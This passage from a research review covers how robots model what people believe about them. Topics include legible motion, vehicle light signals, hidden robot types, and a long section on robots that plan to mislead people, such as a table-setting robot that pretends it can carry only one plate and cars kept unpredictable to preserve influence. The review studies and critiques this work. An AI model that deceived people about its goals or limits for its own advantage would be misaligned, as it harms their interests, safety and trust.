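The proof takes a few lines. Let C(a) be the task cost of an action a, and E(a) the squared error it will leave in the person's estimate. Take two weights, with η₂ larger than η₁, and let a₂ and a₁ be the best actions under each. Because each action is the best one for its own weight:

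C(a₂) + η₂E(a₂) ≤ C(a₁) + η₂E(a₁)

C(a₁) + η₁E(a₁) ≤ C(a₂) + η₁E(a₂)

Adding the two lines cancels the task costs and leaves (η₂ − η₁)(E(a₂) − E(a₁)) ≤ 0. Since η₂ is larger than η₁, E(a₂) can't be larger than E(a₁). A heavier weight on signalling therefore never leaves the person with a worse estimate.

But if E(a₂) is no larger than E(a₁), the second line also implies that C(a₁) is no larger than C(a₂). So a heavier weight never lowers the task cost of the chosen action, and it may raise it. Suppose a gentle slowdown has a task cost of 10 and leaves an error of 4, while hard braking has a task cost of 12 and leaves an error of 1. With η = 0.5, the totals are 12 and 12.5, so the robot slows down gently. With η = 1, they are 14 and 13, so it brakes hard. The person's estimate improves, but the task cost rises by 2.

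The guarantee applies only to a single step, for a given position and given beliefs. An action that is very informative now may put the cars where later actions reveal less. The benefits of informative actions also aren't guaranteed to outweigh their drawbacks over the whole encounter, although the cars crossed sooner in the simulations. The proof also assumes that the robot knows how the person will update their estimate. If the robot is wrong about that, the action it chooses to inform the person may mislead them.

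### How do people update their beliefs?

Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that the other agent's learning dynamics may be unknown when that agent is a person. This is the largest obstacle to using N-PACE on robots among people, because an engineer can look up another robot's learning rule but not a human driver's.

Simple rules for how people update their beliefs can give quite different results. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) lists several candidates for how people revise their belief that an AI system will be correct. In the standard Bayesian version, a person's starting belief counts as much as a certain number of observations, and every new observation has full weight. A weighted version makes new observations count for less or more. Suppose someone starts at 50%, with a prior worth four observations, and then sees ten correct answers in a row. Their belief rises to 86% under the standard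 rule, but only to 71% if each new observation has 30% of its normal weight. Other candidates give less weight to evidence that contradicts what the person already believes, or treat good and bad news differently. These rules concern an AI's accuracy, but a driver forming a view of a robotaxi could follow any of them.

### Learning the rule from data

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) tried to learn the rule by which a person updates their beliefs about the robot, instead of choosing one themselves. They treated those beliefs as a hidden quantity that changes with every observation. A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, takes in what happened at each moment and predicts what the person now believes. Because the researchers couldn't check those beliefs directly, they trained the network to make the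 person's recorded actions as probable as possible, assuming that the person was more likely to choose actions that looked better given their beliefs at the time.

The first test used simulated learners with known rules for updating their beliefs. One kind adjusted its beliefs a little after every observation, while another ignored small surprises. After the network trained on 50 demonstrations in each setting, a robot using it could correct the learners' beliefs about as quickly as a robot given the true rule.

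For the test with people, Tian and colleagues recorded 12 participants steering a robot arm with hand gestures while the software made the arm drift to one side, so they had to learn to compensate. Another ten people then used the arm, sometimes on their own and sometimes with a robot that used the trained network to teach them. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. With its help, participants' commands were closer to the ideal ones (p = 0.001), though they didn't feel they had learned more.

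This is good evidence that a robot can use a learned model of human learning to change what people do. It is much weaker evidence for the tracking that N-PACE needs, because the participants were learning how the arm moved, not what it was trying to achieve. Some of the simulations involved goals, but they were the person's own. The model also assumed that people plan as if the robot exerted no force of its own, which would make little sense for two drivers at a crossing.

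Tian and colleagues mention further problems with their network. It describes an average learner and may fail with someone unusual. If people have a consistent bias that the model leaves out, such as thinking only a moment ahead, the network will attribute the effects of that bias to their beliefs, and the robot may then influence them in ways nobody intended. A neural network also needs a lot of data, but a robotaxi may meet a particular driver only once, for two seconds.

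### Repeated encounters

People who meet the same robot repeatedly provide more data, but their behavior also keeps changing. In a driving-simulator experiment in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), an autonomous car tried to make people slow down. It succeeded at first, but drivers got significantly further along their lane in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001). Some of this change may have come from practice with the simulator, but a rule fitted to people's first few minutes with a robot may still not describe them a week later.

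Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a system for this situation. It tracks a driver's belief about the robot as a number between 0, meaning that the robot will insist on going first, and 1, meaning that it will give way. It separately tracks the driver's current strategy, which can change within seconds. One part of the system works out what the driver should have concluded from the gap between the cars and how fast it was closing:

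new belief = 0.75 × old belief + 0.25 × latest evidence

Seeing the robot merge assertively counts as evidence of 0, so a driver at 0.8 would move to 0.6 after one such merge and to 0.45 after a second. The system combines this calculation with evidence from the driver's own actions. It takes about a tenth of a second per step, and Mun and colleagues have used it on a real vehicle. But they chose the form of the rule and the 0.25 themselves instead of learning them from people.

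In a study with 30 participants, each of whom met three versions of the robot 20 times, the system's estimates of the belief were typically off by about 0.14 to 0.22. Mun and colleagues calculated the comparison figures afterwards from the recorded driving, rather than getting them from the participants. Their formula pulled the answer towards the same moving average that the system used, so the two sets of figures would tend to agree whether or not people follow that rule. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot and how well they could anticipate it, but the study did not use these ratings to check the belief estimates.

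Predicting where drivers will go next is a fairer test, because the predictions can be checked against the drivers' actual positions. The system predicted these about equally well with all three versions of the robot. But Mun and colleagues did not compare it with a predictor that ignores beliefs, so the study doesn't show how much tracking beliefs contributed.

### Doing without a learning rule

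A robot could also try to infer what the person currently believes, without modelling how they came to believe it. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) assumes that each agent solves a game using its own θ and its guess at the other's, much like the model that Wang, Shintre and colleagues fitted to people moving a virtual couch. An observer then searches for the goals and guesses that best reproduce the agents' recent movements. The method holds the guesses constant over a short period and repeats the search as new data come in.

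Khan and colleagues simulated two cars that wanted the same lane, each mistaken about where the other was going. When the mistakes were large, the cars often blocked each other. An observer that assumed both cars knew each other's goals could not recognize the misunderstanding. The new method detected a misunderstanding but at first got the details wrong, inferring that each car thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. Once one car began to change lanes, the method correctly identified where that car thought the other was going. It never fully recovered the other car's belief, because after the cars had separated, that belief no longer affected its driving.

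The wrong answer at the start is hard to avoid. Khan and colleagues prove that even very simple games can have several solutions that are each better than those nearby, so a step-by-step search may settle on the wrong one. A robot also can't infer a belief from behaviour that the belief doesn't influence, which is why N-PACE's proof needs persistent excitation. And since the method has no learning rule, it can't predict how the robot's next action will change the person's belief, which a robot has to know in order to signal.

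### Keeping several rules at once

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, used a person's behaviour to weigh several models of how that person reasons. Participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards by placing cards in two bins. Teachers tend to keep showing examples that fit the rule and forget those that would exclude other rules, so they can easily think the learner has understood when it hasn't. The learner stored several models of the teacher, with different strengths of these biases, and gave more weight to the models that predicted the teacher's choices.

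When the teacher seemed to be wrong about what the learner knew, the learner told them what it thought they were trying to teach and which alternative it still considered possible. Callaghan and colleagues compared this learner with two that didn't track the teacher's beliefs. One made two ordinary statements whenever the belief-tracking model would have sent a message, and the other did so at random moments. The 30 participants in the analysis chose more informative cards after the belief-tracking learner's messages than after those of either other learner (p < 0.003), and they rated its feedback as more useful. But the sessions didn't take less time, and many participants said they couldn't tell the learners apart.

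This is the most direct evidence so far that people do better when a machine tracks their beliefs about it, though the beliefs were about what the learner knew and not about its goals. Speech also makes the problem easier. A card-sorting learner has time to put a correction into words, whereas a car at a crossing has a second or two and can usually correct the other driver only through its own movement. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a robot that compares its own model of its goals and plans with an estimate of the user's version, and chooses what to say to bring the two closer. The comparison is straightforward only because the robot assumes that both versions have the same form. N-PACE relies on a similar assumption when it represents everything a person thinks about the robot's goals as a value of θ.

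## Should a robot act so as to make its goals clear?

A robot that can estimate what a person believes about it can also choose actions that correct the belief. But clear actions usually take time or effort, and Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) showed in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that even a person and a robot who want the same thing sometimes do better if the robot's type stays hidden. Much research on robots that work with people assumes instead that a helpful robot should correct the person's belief whenever it can.

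### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of a robot's movement. A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but at first it looks almost the same as a reach for the left-hand cup. A path that swings out to the right is less predictable but more legible.

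In terms of probability, predictable motion maximizes P(path | goal), while legible motion maximizes P(goal | path). A simplified version of the model behind this works much like noisy rationality:

P(cup | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra length)

The extra length for a cup is how much longer the whole movement would be than a straight reach if the hand now went directly to that cup. Suppose the cups are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 4 cm to the left and the other 4 cm to the right. A quarter of the way along a straight reach for the right-hand cup, the extra length is 0 for that cup and 0.26 cm for the other, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a 57% chance. If the hand is instead 5 cm to the right after moving the same distance forward, the extra lengths are 1.0 and 2.3 cm, and the chance rises to 79%, so the robot makes its goal much clearer by travelling one centimetre further.

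Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested the idea online with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human arm. Some of them stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded fast, correct guesses, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73 (p = 0.019), but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation. HERB's supposedly predictable path also did not match what people expected. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object.

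In a further experiment, people guessed the robot's goal better as its path became more exaggerated, but only up to a point. With the most exaggerated path, more of them thought the robot was heading for neither object. The model allowed for only two goals, but the observers could think of others. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far a legible path could depart from the expected one. They also found that a legible path could pass closer to an obstacle than the predictable path did, so making the goal clear may reduce the robot's safety margin.

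### What does the other person need to know?

Early work on legible motion mostly had people watch a robot without having to get past it. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a slow wheeled robot came the other way. They compared five versions of the robot. The time in the table is how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass comfortably, at least 0.8 metres apart.

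| What the robot's motion signalled | Time (s) | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

The robot could only be going to the far end, so signalling its destination was useless. The clearest way to signal it was to drive straight ahead, which often meant driving straight at the person. People needed to know which side the robot would pass on. Similarly, a driver at a crossing may need to know only who will go first, not the exact value of the robot's θ.

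The times don't show that people understood the robot sooner, because a robot that moves aside early widens the gap whatever the person thinks. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. In a second study, 45 other people answered questions about a recording while they walked. The two adaptive versions still settled the encounter earlier than the version without signals, but participants rated all three about the same.

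A robot can also use motion to show its guess about what the person wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a user steers with a joystick while software guesses the target and helps. In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, users of the ordinary system correctly named the software's guess 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With moderately legible assistance, they named it correctly 96% of the time. When 15 people used a real robot arm, legible assistance reduced their effort at the controls by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that when the software is confident but wrong, legible assistance could make the mistake more noticeable and harder for users to ignore, though the experiments did not test this.

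### Lights and displays on vehicles

A car could use lights or a text display instead of changing its path. In Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi's *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), pedestrians crossed earlier and felt safer when driverless cars had such displays, but crossing earlier is better only if the car is going to stop.

*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) used virtual reality to test a case in which a car's signals might not make its goal clear. The car slowed down either to let the participant cross or to join a queue at a traffic light further on. In some trials it flashed its headlights or showed a pulsing band of light as it began to slow, regardless of why it was slowing. The table gives the share of trials in which people crossed while the car was still between 6 and 39 metres away.

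| | No signal | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car stopping for the pedestrian** | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| **Car joining the queue** | 11% | 7% | 17% |

British drivers often flash their headlights to give way, so participants were more willing to act on this signal, even when the car was not stopping for them. Flashing headlights also led to more collisions than the unfamiliar light band. Participants became more cautious over repeated trials, but a pedestrian on a real street may not get the chance to learn from a mistake. According to *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), no display design has yet become the standard.

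### Teaching a reward function by example

Legible motion can show which cup a robot is reaching for, but it reveals little about how the robot weighs speed against safety. A person needs a rough idea of the robot's θ to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to teach people the θ of a simulated car by showing them examples of its driving.

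Most driving is a poor lesson, because aggressive and careful cars behave alike on an empty road. The researchers therefore searched 21,216 highway situations for those in which the car's best behaviour would most increase a viewer's belief in the true θ:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

The choice of examples depends on how people judge whether an example fits a given θ. A perfect reasoner would rule out every θ for which the car's path was not exactly the best one, so the software needed only one example to teach it. Real people can't make such fine distinctions. The most successful model assumed that a viewer rules out a θ only if its best path looks clearly different from the one in the example. People who saw examples chosen with this model were better at recognizing the car's behaviour in new situations than people who saw the single example (p = 0.025).

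They were not significantly better than people who saw eight random situations (p = 0.23). Huang, Held and colleagues found that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front, which probably explains the result. When the software also made sure to show the car's different manoeuvres, people did better than those who saw random situations (p = 0.049). That is weak evidence, since the researchers arrived at this method after several comparisons.

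A later network by Tian and colleagues learns from data how people update their beliefs, so an engineer doesn't have to choose among hand-written models. But teaching people through examples takes time, which a passenger could spend before a first ride and another driver at a crossing could not.

### The case for an opaque robot

Sagheb and colleagues consider a person and a robot with the same reward function, which both know. Only the robot knows its type. A *capable* robot can help with any part of the task, while a limited one, which they call "confused", can help only with the easier part. The robot's behaviour is *transparent* if the person ends up with different beliefs depending on the robot's type, and *opaque* if the person ends up with the same belief either way.

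To find the best behaviour, they treat the physical state s and the person's belief b as a single combined state. Its value is:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(type) × V(next s, next b)

Here r(s) is the reward in the current state. The sum is over the robot's possible types, and the maximum is over the person's action together with one action for each type. The actions that achieve the maximum form a Bayesian equilibrium, because neither side can gain by departing from a plan that is best for both. Otherwise, this is the *Bellman equation*, in which the value of a state is the reward now plus the value of what comes next. A solver starts at the last step and works backwards.

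This is much easier than finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium between agents with different goals. Only one side has a hidden type, both sides rank outcomes the same way, and in most of the simulations a fixed rule updates the person's belief after each robot action.

The formula can undervalue revealing the robot's type when the person learns slowly. It weights future outcomes by the person's belief about the type, although the robot knows its own type. This gives the right average over the two types if the person updates correctly. Otherwise, the formula may count a robot as probably limited even after it has just proved it is capable.

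### A worked example

The person and the robot start at 0.6 and move together along a line from 0 to 2. They have five steps, and earn 1 for finishing at the nearer block, at 0, or 2 for finishing at the farther block, at 2. At each step the person can move them by 0.2 in either direction or do nothing. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, but a limited robot can only add 0.1 to the left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

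The farther block is 1.4 away. If the person and a capable robot both push right at every step, they can cover 1.5, so they have to start at once and can't waste a push. With a limited robot, they can't reach it. The nearer block is only two steps away if both push left.

| Plan | Capable robot (20%) | Limited robot (80%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right throughout | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
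| Try right once, and learn the type at once | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Try right once, but learn too little to continue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the person learns quickly, the robot should reveal its type. The person pushes right, and a capable robot does the same, which takes them to 0.9. They can then go on to the farther block. A limited robot pushes left, which leaves them at 0.7 with plenty of time to turn back.

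The test is useless if the person learns slowly. At 0.9, the person has to decide whether to push right again. If they do and the robot turns out to be limited, they will be at 1.0 with three steps left, too far from either block. Going on therefore earns 2 if the robot is capable and nothing if it is limited, while turning back earns a certain 1, so going on makes sense only if the person is more than 50% sure that the robot is capable. A single push would have to raise their belief by more than 30 percentage points, or they will turn back.

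In Sagheb and colleagues' solution, both types of robot head for the nearer block from the start. Sagheb and colleagues call this case *fully opaque* because the person can't expose the robot's type by doing something unexpected. Once the robot has pushed left, the farther block is out of reach whatever the person does. From a start at 1.0, the best behaviour is still to go left, but if the person pushes right, a capable robot can change direction and help reach the farther block. That case is *rationally opaque*, since the robot's type stays hidden only as long as the person acts optimally.

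In the fully opaque case, the simulated person becomes certain that the robot is limited, even when it is capable, instead of staying at 20%. The person counts every push to the left as evidence that the robot is limited, whereas someone who knew that both types would go left would learn nothing from it.

### When does opacity pay?

Sagheb and colleagues then solved the game for many starting positions and beliefs, on the line and with a simulated robot arm that could reach three targets. Opaque behaviour was best for a smaller share of starting points when the interaction was longer or the person learned faster, and for a larger share when the person forgot what they had learned after each step. In very short interactions, opaque behaviour was sometimes best even with an ideal learner.

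They explain that revealing the type uses up steps that the team needs for the task. Sometimes the type is also not worth revealing. In the example above, four steps would be too few to reach the farther block even with a capable robot, so the person would do the same thing whatever the robot's type.

Sagheb and colleagues also ran two studies with a total of 43 people. In the first, 30 people shared control of a simulated car online, for three steps at a time. The participants earned more with the opaque robot than with one that received a bonus for revealing its type (p < 0.05). The difference was significant for passing another car and for turning, but the researchers report no such result for parking. Their test treated 180 pairs of trials as independent, although they came from only 30 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

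In the second study, 13 people built towers with a real robot arm. The capable type of robot could pick up large or small blocks, and the limited type could pick up only small ones. Participants identified the robot's type correctly 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing. But they scored higher with the opaque robot (p < 0.001). People had no clear preference between the transparent and opaque robots in either study.

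The scoring of the towers helps explain this. The team gained 0.5 when the person and the robot picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while each taller block added only 0.1. A mismatch instead of a match therefore lowered the score by 1, more than the 0.6 that a tower of six tall blocks could add. The opaque robot picked the same block whatever its type, so participants could match it without knowing what else it could do. In Dragan and colleagues' terms, its actions may have been predictable even though its type was not legible.

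Both studies used tasks in which, according to the theory, the robot should be opaque. They support the claim that such tasks exist, but they don't test whether people do better with a transparent robot in tasks where, according to the theory, it should be transparent.

### Modelling uncertainty without removing it

An opaque robot still has to account for the person's uncertainty. In the worked example, a capable expert-peer robot would assume the person knew its type. It would push right and expect the person to do the same, while the person pushed left. If neither changed course, they would finish at 0.1 and earn nothing. The robot could get the smaller reward by replanning after the first step, but a robot that allowed for the person's doubt would have gone left immediately.

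A designer must therefore decide separately whether the robot should model what the person doesn't know and whether it should put any effort into changing it. The signalling term in N-PACE makes the robot prefer to correct the person's estimate, whereas Sagheb and colleagues' robot does so only if that will increase the team's reward. More information also isn't always more useful. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports that showing users all the probabilities in a robot's belief did not consistently improve coordination or trust any further.

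### Does the result carry over to safety?

This result carries over only if the reward function fully accounts for the harm of accidents. Suppose that revealing the robot's type lowers the team's score by 0.2 points, and that hiding it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury. Hiding the type is then better if the reward function subtracts less than 2,000 points for an injury, and worse if it subtracts more. The scores in the two studies measured things like progress along a road and the height of a tower, so they can't settle which is better when injuries are possible.

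The length of the interaction also depends on what the designer counts as one interaction. A factory worker may build one tower in a minute but work beside the same arm for years. In the worked example, the person ends up wrongly certain that a capable robot is limited, which does no harm because the game is over. A real worker would take that belief into the next task and might step into an area they think the arm can't reach.

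On the other hand, a robot that behaves the same way whatever its type may be safer to stand near, because people can anticipate its next move. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's motion become more predictable as uncertainty increases. If motion can't resolve an ambiguity, the robot should explicitly yield or ask.

Hidden limits on what a robot can do are a harder case. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives as an example the requirement that a decision aid notify its operator when a problem is beyond its capability. An opaque robot that didn't disclose its limits would break such a rule. But in Sagheb and colleagues' model, revealing the robot's type uses up steps because the robot can do so only through its actions. A label on the arm, or a sentence before work starts, could warn people without using any steps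 that the robot can't lift the large blocks.

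## Can a robot exploit what a person does not know about it?

An opaque robot that shares the person's goal hides its type only when this helps them both. If their goals differ, the robot may gain from a false belief at the person's expense, even if nobody programmed it to deceive. Losey and Sadigh showed that misleading behaviour can arise from ordinary planning once the robot's model of the person includes how they learn about the robot.

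In one example, a robot is helping someone set the table. It could carry two plates from the kitchen but brings only one. The person concludes that it can't carry two and fetches the rest.

### Four models of the person

The robot in this work knows both sets of reward parameters, while the person knows only their own. What the robot should do depends on how it expects the person to respond, and Losey and Sadigh compare four possibilities:

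- A *fully informed* person already knows the robot's θ. This is the expert-peer assumption. The robot never tries to mislead such a person, because in its model there is no ignorance to use.
- A person who is *teachable at will* believes whatever θ the robot would like them to believe, without needing any evidence.
- A *rational* person starts from a prior, learns from the robot's actions, and realizes that the robot chooses those actions with their beliefs in mind.
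- A *trusting* person also learns from the robot's actions but takes them at face value. They read each action as that of a robot that thinks they already know its θ. In other words, they assume that the robot makes the expert-peer assumption.

Planning for a rational person means solving a Bayesian game. A trusting person is much easier to plan for, because they never reason about the robot's reasoning. The robot can predict their next action from the physical state, their θ and their current belief, so it has an ordinary one-agent planning problem in which its actions change both the person's belief and the positions of the plates.

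### The plates

The game has two rounds. In each round, the robot and the person can each carry up to two plates, but a prohibitive penalty stops them from both carrying in the same round. At the end, each gets 1 for every plate on the table. For each round, each also loses θ times the square of the number of plates they carried, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

The penalty for carrying one plate is θ, and the penalty for carrying two is 4θ. A single plate is therefore worth carrying if θ is below 1, and a second is worth adding if 3θ is below 1, or θ is below 1/3. Here both the person and the robot would be willing to carry two at a time, and Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot then does the work.

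| Robot's model of the person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Teachable at will | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, with a broad prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, with a confident prior | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

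When the person is fully informed, the robot carries four plates and earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4. The person does nothing and earns 4.

With a trusting person, the robot brings one plate in the first round. The person reasons that a robot with θ below 1/3 would have brought two, and one with θ above 1 would have brought none. If the person initially thought every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, their estimate of θ is now 2/3, the average of the remaining values, so they carry two plates in the second round. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4, the person has lost 2, and the table is a plate short. If the robot had brought nothing at first, it would have misled the person even more, but the table would have ended up with only two plates and the robot would have earned 2.

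Carrying two plates adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the person's reward, the same as sitting still while the robot brings one more. So the trick works only if there is a convention that both sides expect the person to follow, which is to take over when the robot can carry just one plate.

### How a rational person escapes

A rational person asks which robots would gain by bringing one plate. A robot earns 3 − θ if it brings one plate and the trick works, and 4 − 8θ if it carries everything. The trick earns more when θ is above 1/7, so any robot with θ between 1/7 and 1 might bring a single plate.

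Under the broad prior, the average over that range is 4/7. This is still above 1/3, so the person helps. They know the robot may be misleading them, but robots that really would carry only one plate outnumber those that are pretending by seven to two.

Suppose the person was already confident that the robot doesn't mind carrying things, with a prior proportional to exp(−θ/0.1). A trusting person still rules out all values of θ below 1/3 and ends up with an estimate of 0.43. A rational person also considers values between 1/7 and 1/3, which this prior makes far more likely than those of true one-plate robots, so their estimate stays below 0.25. This person won't help, so the robot carries all four plates.

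The person can't always ignore single plates, though. If they did, no robot would gain by pretending, and a single plate would be honest evidence again. The same circularity arises with the careful driver who bluffs. If the two can still avoid carrying in the same round, then in equilibrium robots with θ above about 0.23 bring one plate, and the person then helps about a third of the time. A robot with θ = 0.2 falls below that threshold and does better by carrying everything.

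### Pushing a table and balancing a pole

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table to a target one metre away. Both aimed to get it there with little effort. The robot's θ, the weight it put on avoiding effort, averaged 5. The person initially estimated θ at about 0.1, so they expected the robot to do most of the work. They revised this estimate whenever the robot's push differed from their prediction.

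Two of the robots, one that assumed the person was fully informed and one that assumed the person could be taught at will, always pushed the table towards the target. The robot that planned for a trusting person first pulled it the wrong way, so the person concluded that the robot cared little about the target and pushed harder. This robot used more total effort than the other two, but the table finished closer to the target, and both the robot and the person did better on their own objectives.

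Losey and Sadigh describe the pull as misleading. But because the person's first estimate was about fifty times too low, much of the change may have brought it closer to the truth. The simulation shows that acting against the task can help if it changes the person's belief. It is weaker evidence that a false belief can benefit both the person and the robot.

Pulling did not help this robot when the simulated people never revised their estimate or simply expected it to repeat its last action. With these people, it could do worse than the other two robots. Its losses were smaller if it assumed that people learn quickly, because it then pulled less.

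In a study with 10 participants, a person and a robot jointly controlled a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. One version of the robot always helped. The other pushed the wrong way at the start so that the person would take over. Participants spent more of the time at the controls with this second version (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). They also agreed less that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright (3.45 against 5.60 on a seven-point scale), though they felt they understood its objective about as well as the helpful version's (5.05 against 5.45, p = 0.38).

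The participants were only partly mistaken. Losey and Sadigh also rewarded the robot for getting people involved, so its goal did differ somewhat from the participants' goal. The robot followed a fixed rule inspired by the trusting model and didn't track anyone's beliefs. The study shows that a few unhelpful actions can change what people think a robot wants, but not that a planner would discover such actions by itself when working with real people.

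Losey and Sadigh see a use for the effect in rehabilitation, where robots tend to help too much and patients let the robot do the exercise.

### One model, two uses

To mislead people, a robot needs the same estimate of their beliefs that lets it allow for their mistakes. N-PACE's signalling term, for example, penalizes the robot when people misunderstand it. If an engineer replaced the robot's true θ in this term with another number, the robot would try to convince people that it had goals it doesn't have, and the rest of the software wouldn't need to change.

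An expert-peer robot can mislead people by accident but never as part of a plan. This is an advantage of the expert-peer assumption, which otherwise causes misreadings. A designer who removes the assumption also loses that protection against planned deception.

Chen and colleagues' robot takes a middle course by using its second-order belief only to interpret what people do. It doesn't predict how its next action will change the person's belief, so it can't plan a deception or a helpful signal. The danger arises when a robot predicts how beliefs will change, chooses its actions accordingly, and has an objective that differs from the person's.

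### Do people keep falling for it?

People who meet the same robot repeatedly may learn to recognize how it is trying to influence them. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had 45 online participants each encounter a simulated car 36 times. The car tried to make them yield. By the end, they passed it significantly more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start.

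The researchers addressed this by making the robot harder to read. They added a term to its reward that grows with the person's uncertainty about whether the robot cares about coordinating, for instance by avoiding a collision. They acknowledge that such a robot may "mislead" people to keep its influence.

In an experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room while a drone kept crossing their path. The drone switched unpredictably between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings per person, it spent less time backing off than a drone that always gave way at the same distance (p < 0.001). But the reported statistical test implies 328 pairs of crossings, and 11 people with 25 crossings each give only 275.

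*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* extends the idea to a car that models how people adapt. Twenty people met three versions of a simulated car 60 times each. By the end, the version that modelled adaptation was still slowing drivers on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. Adding random noise to the car's actions didn't preserve its influence. Participants found the car that modelled adaptation harder to predict and felt that they had to change their driving more. They were scored partly on their progress, so the car's influence worked against them. But it also had fewer collisions at the intersection than either of the other versions.

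Mun and colleagues measured how this kind of influence affects trust. In their study of repeated merging, people took advantage of a transparent car that tended to yield, and got further ahead of it over time. An unpredictable car kept its place, but the median ratings for trust and comfort both fell from 5 to 2 out of 7. A third car became unpredictable only when it had been failing to merge or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. It kept its place about as well as the unpredictable car, and was rated 3 for trust and 4 for comfort.

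Mun and colleagues conclude that a car must be unpredictable to keep its influence, because in their simulation a predictable but assertive car did no better than the yielding one. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive after being sure for a while, so the result follows largely from that rule. The people in the study never met a car that was both predictable and assertive. Such a car might be hard to exploit even if it hid nothing.

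People can lose trust in a robot when they notice it deceiving them, even if they enjoy the deception. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared ordinary handovers with playful ones in the style of ice cream sellers who keep whisking the cone away. People found the teasing robot more enjoyable and engaging, but rated it much lower for reliability, transparency and safety. The plate robot would not lose trust in this way unless someone noticed its deception.

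### Steering people into revealing their goals

A robot can also influence people to reveal what they want. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for *critical decision points*, situations where people with different goals would do different things next. If the ingredients on the counter suit both a salad and a stew, a cook who puts the kale in the bowl shows which one they are making. The robot plans several moves ahead and favours actions that lead to these points while still helping with the task.

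Ghose and colleagues compared the new method with an adapted version of the one behind the self-driving car that edged into a lane to test a driver. In a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, the adapted method added about seven unnecessary steps because the robot often did something specific to the wrong recipe. The new method added 0.7 because its robot did jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and left the steps that revealed the recipe to the person.

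In hide-and-seek, a robot can use the same idea against the person. The seeker shows itself so that the hider flees towards a decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes next. In trials with real robots, it caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that only closed in on the hider took 24 more steps, and one that explored at random took 39 more.

One of the researchers steered the hider along preset strategies, and one also played the cook in the trials with a real robot arm, so the experiments don't show how an unsuspecting person would react. The method assumes that people act rationally, keep the same goal and follow one of a known set of strategies. In effect, it also assumes that they are trusting, because a hider who realized why the seeker had withdrawn could mislead it in turn by setting off in the wrong direction.

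### Allowing only truthful signals

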